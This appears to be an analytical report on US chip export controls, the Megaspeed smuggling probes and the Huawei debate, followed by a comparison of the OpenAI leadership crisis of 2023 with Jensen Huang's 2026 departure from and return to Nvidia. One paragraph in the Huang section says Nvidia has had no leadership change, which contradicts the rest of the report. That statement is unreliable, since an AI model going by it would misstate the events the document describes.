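The rental rule could cost Nvidia much more than the end of H200 sales. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could reduce data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. That is 6% to 8% of the roughly $740 billion that Kress's forecast implies for fiscal 2028. The actual loss may be smaller because Nvidia has more orders than it can fill and could sell many of the chips elsewhere.

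### Megaspeed and the smuggling cases

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company that rents Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers to Chinese customers. US authorities suspect it of also diverting restricted chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and calls its business "legitimate and lawful". According to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), it has hired an American law firm to count its GPUs and check its compliance. A complete and independent count would be useful evidence because any chips found in its Malaysian data centers have not been diverted to China.

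The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and US agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

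Singapore's police had started their own inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations about servers that companies had exported through Singapore to Malaysia, and into whether the servers had then gone elsewhere. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) gives the results so far. In February 2026 the police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's chief executive until 2025, had committed offenses connected with the declarations. But they concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role, and they issued her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore.

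This finding doesn't clear Megaspeed. The police are still investigating the company and six other people. Their inquiry also concerns different offenses from the American one, because Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls. The police also lacked some of the records they needed. According to the ministry, the US server maker Supermicro gave limited cooperation, and repeated requests to American authorities for help produced little.

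In November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, a register of buyers that need a license for any item covered by US export rules. The department will deny their applications by default. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. The listing came 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce had acted late, and Trump suggested that the delay may have been meant to protect relations with China.

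Prosecutors have made more specific allegations in other cases. On June 1, 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Nvidia's general counsel and the head of its board's audit committee. She asked them to answer questions by June 18 about the company's compliance with export law and the accuracy of its public statements. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Probes NVIDIA's Compliance With Export Control Laws and Regulations* (2026) lists the allegations behind the letter, including that smugglers shipped or tried to ship $160 million worth of H100s and H200s and that servers worth $510 million were diverted. Warren contrasted these allegations with Huang's claim that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

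The claim of "no evidence" was too strong once prosecutors had brought these cases, although they are allegations rather than convictions and don't show that Nvidia knew of any smuggling. Nvidia has since expanded its compliance program. On November 30 it said it would use its Fleet Intelligence software with cloud companies outside the United States, covering more than 100,000 GPUs. At the rack price of about $42,000 per GPU, 100,000 GPUs would be worth about $4.2 billion, or 4% of one quarter's data-center revenue.

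### Do the controls help Huawei?

US officials argue that advanced chips could end up in Chinese military supercomputers. There is little public evidence of this, and the two companies the Institute for Progress named, Tencent and DeepSeek, are commercial. But the same chips can also be used for military work, which a government would have strong reason to hide. Other supporters of the controls worry more about AI itself. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants the US to sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment for making them, and warns that access to US chips could speed up China's AI development. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, so he has a commercial interest in supporting the controls, as Huang does in opposing them.

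Huang presented Nvidia's case to two House committees on December 1. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* summarizes his prepared remarks. He argued that if American companies can't sell in China, Huawei gets a protected market where it can grow and set technical standards. He compared this to the race to build 5G mobile networks, which he thinks the US lost. In 2025 he valued China's AI market at $50 billion.

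China's own chips provide some evidence for both sides of the debate over export controls. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. The comparison covers only two sites, but supporters of the controls would hope to see a gap that wide.

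Huawei's low chip production also weakens Huang's argument, at least for now, because a protected market is worth less to a company that can't make enough chips to supply it. But the low production is probably due more to the separate controls on chipmaking equipment than to limits on Nvidia's sales, so it is weaker evidence on whether to sell the H200.

DeepSeek provides better support for Huang's position. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports DeepSeek's statement that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Other developers can use the published code too, which would reduce their need for Nvidia's CUDA software. But the code is for running models, so it doesn't show that Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's for training the largest ones.

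China held back imports when Washington allowed the H20 and then the H200, so lifting the US controls would not by itself return the market to Nvidia. This is the hardest fact for Huang to answer. He could plausibly reply that Beijing learned from the controls not to rely on an American supplier, but that is mainly an argument about what the US should have done in 2022. The case for the controls looks stronger over the next few years, while Huawei is short of chips, and would weaken if Huawei learned to make them in much larger numbers.

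### What 2% of revenue can buy

Financial reporting gave a cost for the H20 decision within a week and for the H200 halt within a day. It also shows how little Nvidia now depends on direct sales to China, since its revenue forecast rose without them. It can't easily show how many of the chips sold elsewhere are used for Chinese companies. Direct sales were 2% of data-center revenue in the October quarter, but Technopolis News reports that critics trace as much as 20% of Nvidia's revenue to demand linked to China. Revenue figures can't resolve this discrepancy, because a chip can be bought in one country, run in another and rented by a company in a third.

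Chip sales that are small for Nvidia can also supply a large amount of compute to an AI laboratory. At $20,000 to $40,000 a chip, the $2.4 billion of Hopper sales comes to 60,000 to 120,000 chips, about 30 to 60 times as many as DeepSeek reported using to train V3. The $160 million in one of Warren's smuggling cases comes to 4,000 to 8,000. Newer models probably need more than V3 did, but a shipment too small to affect Nvidia's results could still be enough to train a capable model.

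## Leadership changes at OpenAI and Nvidia

A public company has to disclose its quarterly sales, but it doesn't have to explain why its chief executive is leaving. Reporters therefore cover such a departure quickly, with little more than the company's statement. Two of the largest departures in the AI industry were reversed within two weeks: OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and Nvidia's board accepted Jensen Huang's resignation in November 2026. No confirmed byline links Kif Leswing to the coverage of either case.

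### Altman's dismissal and return

OpenAI announced on Friday, November 17, 2023 that Altman was out and that Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, would be interim CEO. *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023) reported the news that afternoon and quoted the board's explanation that Altman "was not consistently candid" with it. The blog post *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023) quotes more of OpenAI's statement, in which the directors said that this lack of candor had hindered their work and that they had lost confidence in his leadership. They gave no example of anything he had misstated or withheld. They also removed Greg Brockman, a co-founder, as chairman, and he quit that evening.

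Murati soon wanted both men back. On Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as Robison (2023) reported in *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO*. In *OpenAI’s meltdown*, Confino (2023) counted Shear as OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Within hours Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group.

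About 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman returned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised all of them jobs. Carter (2023) noted in *OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk* that some signers could lose their right to work in the United States. Murati signed, as did Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had voted Altman out.

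Late on November 21, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return as CEO. He formally resumed the role on November 29 with a new three-member board, according to *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO* (Metz, 2023). Only one of the four directors who had dismissed him kept a seat. Microsoft, which had received no warning of the dismissal, gained a nonvoting observer on the board.

### Why the decision didn't hold

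A nonprofit controlled the company that developed and sold ChatGPT. The nonprofit's directors chose new directors themselves, and their duty was to its mission of building AI that benefits humanity. They owed investors much less than an ordinary board does. Axios' *What we know on Sam Altman's shock exit* (2023) noted that even the biggest shareholders had limited power under this structure. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no vote. The board had six members, including Altman and Brockman, so the other four could remove both men without anyone else's approval.

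The directors had the legal power to choose OpenAI's chief executive, but they did not control the computing power and staff the company needed to operate. Microsoft supplied the computing power and had rights to use OpenAI's existing technology, so Altman's new group could have continued much of the same work at Microsoft. If most of the staff had followed him, the directors would have been left with valuable software and almost nobody to develop it.

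Carter describes the letter as a sign of loyalty to Altman. Employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell some of their shares. That sale went through in February 2024 and valued the company at about $80 billion. Employees had both reasons to want Altman back, so the number of signatures can't show which mattered more.

The board had also misjudged its support. That December, Time magazine reported that the directors had expected more resistance from investors and the press than from inside the company, partly because senior leaders had brought them complaints about Altman. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes a later book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, which describes shifting alliances among these insiders. Specific evidence might have persuaded some employees, but publishing it could have exposed the executives who had supplied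 it.

In March 2024, the law firm WilmerHale finished reviewing Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. The firm concluded that the old directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI published a summary and kept the full report private. Fortune reported that month that Altman would rejoin the board.

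Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted against Altman, gave her reasons publicly in May 2024. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, quotes her saying that the board learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. She also said Altman had not told the board that he owned OpenAI's startup fund. Toner was defending her own decision, and the review was for a board that had already taken Altman back. The two accounts are still compatible, because a board can have good reasons to distrust an executive without being obliged to dismiss him.

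### Huang's eleven days away

Nvidia's case began with a national security concern. On October 29, 2026, The New York Times reported that US intelligence had linked Jensen Huang to Alice Huang, the former head of the cloud company Megaspeed, who is not related to him. Hanson writes in *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback* that some officials suspected her of working for China's Ministry of State Security, but that no public evidence shows Jensen Huang knowingly helped Chinese intelligence.

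China's foreign ministry called the spying allegations "unsubstantiated" and a smear, according to Grantham-Philips (2026), in *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO*. Nvidia said it had "no reason to believe" that its secrets or national security had been compromised. On November 8, the board opened an independent investigation into whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang, and said it had confidence in him.

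OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, and named Mira Murati interim chief executive. Emmett Shear replaced her within days. Altman returned later that month, and Bret Taylor became chair of a new board. Nvidia has had no comparable change. Jensen Huang, who co-founded the company in 1993, has been its chief executive since then.

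Jones gave the first official reason for Huang's resignation on November 17, at the start of Nvidia's earnings call, citing "personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct". Huang had publicly offered to return that morning, but Jones told analysts that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". The directors may have been less united than this sounded, because *‘We’ve got this’* (Dina, 2026) cites a Semafor report that three of them still backed Huang.

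On November 23 the board unanimously reinstated Huang. Nvidia said that talks with him had satisfied the directors about his candor, and that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had made them confident he posed no national security risk. The board promised to complete the unfinished investigation into the intelligence concern.

The company didn't name the officials or describe what they had told the board. Trump said he had pressed the board to bring Huang back, according to CNA's *US lawmakers criticise Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (2026). He also said the directors had done "what we wanted them to do", according to PBS News' *Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia sparks fury in Congress* (2026). Huang later testified that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board.

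The officials' assurance deserves some suspicion because they wanted a particular outcome, though they could see intelligence that the directors couldn't. A Justice Department official also said on December 3 that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). That claim is narrower than the board's, because an executive who has done nothing wrong may still be a security risk if a foreign intelligence service targets him.

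### What Congress has asked since

Members of both parties wanted to know what the board's assurance was based on. *Fury in Congress over Huang's reinstatement as lawmakers move forward with hearings* (Mascaro and Jalonick, 2026) reports that Senator John Curtis, a Republican, asked which officials had weighed in and what they had told the board. Senator John Cornyn, also a Republican, asked whether the FBI had given Huang a defensive briefing, which warns someone that a foreign service may be targeting them. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, called for an inquiry into trading in Nvidia's shares before the announcement.

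Huang answered Cornyn's question before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. In his prepared testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said that he had never received such a briefing about Alice Huang, had not believed she was a spy and had never given her confidential information. If he is right about the briefing, the government should also explain why he did not receive one, because Trump had reportedly learned of the intelligence findings well before they became public.

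The senators also asked about chips, and Huang said he now believed that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, retreating from his earlier claim that there was no evidence of diversion. He maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them.

Republican Senator Pete Ricketts called for subpoenas to make Nvidia's directors testify about what they knew. Huang said he had not volunteered information about his relationships and that the board had not asked him directly until recently. The committee has also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17. Democrats take control of Congress in January and plan further investigations.

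### Who had the power

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How he left | The board dismissed him | The board accepted his resignation |
| Who elects the directors | The directors themselves | Shareholders |
| Who pressed for his return | Staff, Microsoft and other investors | Trump, large shareholders and technology executives |
| Time away | About five days until the deal, 12 until formal reinstatement | 11 days from the announcement |
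| Reason given on the first day | Lack of candor, without examples | None |
| Main later disclosures | Summary of a law firm's review, and a former director's account | The chair's remarks, and Huang's testimony to Congress |

Both boards had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but both gave way to people who had no vote. At OpenAI, the pressure came from employees who could have left together. Employees seem to have mattered less at Nvidia, where Huang's best-known supporters were outside the company. Elon Musk said he had signed a petition for Huang's return, and the Wall Street analyst Dan Ives described pressure from major shareholders.

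The US government doesn't choose Nvidia's directors, but it decides which chips the company can export. So the board had good reason to care what the president wanted, even if nobody threatened it. There is no public evidence that anyone did.

CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* cites a governance expert who called the rehiring a "lack of courage". The board could defend its choice of Huang by saying that it works for shareholders, some of the largest of whom wanted him back, and that Nvidia's shares had fallen more than 4% on the day it announced his resignation. These points are a weaker defense of the timing, because the directors would have known more about the risk they were accepting if they had waited for their own investigation.

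### What the first day can establish

A first-day story can usually establish that an executive has left, when the change takes effect, who takes over and how the shares react. For a public company, much of this comes from a filing that US rules require within four business days of a chief executive leaving. The filing generally doesn't have to explain why the executive left. Nvidia submitted its filing at 8:52 a.m. on November 12, and secwatch.observer's *Jensen Huang resigns as NVIDIA CEO* (2026) shows that the filing gave November 11 as the resignation date. OpenAI was privately held and didn't have to file.

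About an hour after the filing, Martin (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*, reported that Huang had resigned "after" becoming embroiled in scandal. Martin chose the word well, because it gave the order of events without claiming to know what the directors discussed. Jones confirmed five days later that the scandal and the resignation were connected.

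The early German article *Nvidia-Chef Jensen Huang resigniert* (2026) wrongly told investors that the resignation was a formality and that Nvidia had reappointed Huang in the same step under a new contract. Checking Nvidia's announcement, which named Kress as Huang's replacement, could have prevented the error.

The reason for a departure is harder to check. On the day OpenAI dismissed Altman, the blogger who quoted OpenAI's statement guessed that "something really bad" was behind the dismissal. The guess was natural given the harsh announcement, but WilmerHale's review later pointed to a breakdown in trust. A reporter with good sources inside the company might have learned this sooner, though probably from people on one side of the dispute.

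No one can know on the first day whether a leadership change will last. Ives said on November 15 that he saw "no chance" of Huang returning, but Huang returned eight days later. Jones was the person best placed to know, and even Jones's refusal held for only six days. Reporters were right to publish the refusal as the board's position, but it was a poor guide to what the board would do under more pressure.

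The November 17 financial call also gave reporters little information about why Huang, Nvidia's founder, had resigned, though it covered the company's record sales in detail. Jones refused to take questions about the resignation, and in about 20 minutes none of the eight analysts who spoke asked about Huang by name.

Later inquiries can go further because investigators can read internal messages and interview the people involved, and Congress can compel testimony. But they are slow, and their findings don't always become public. WilmerHale's inquiry took three months, and OpenAI released only a summary. Nvidia has promised to finish its investigation, but it did not promise to publish the results when it announced Huang's return.
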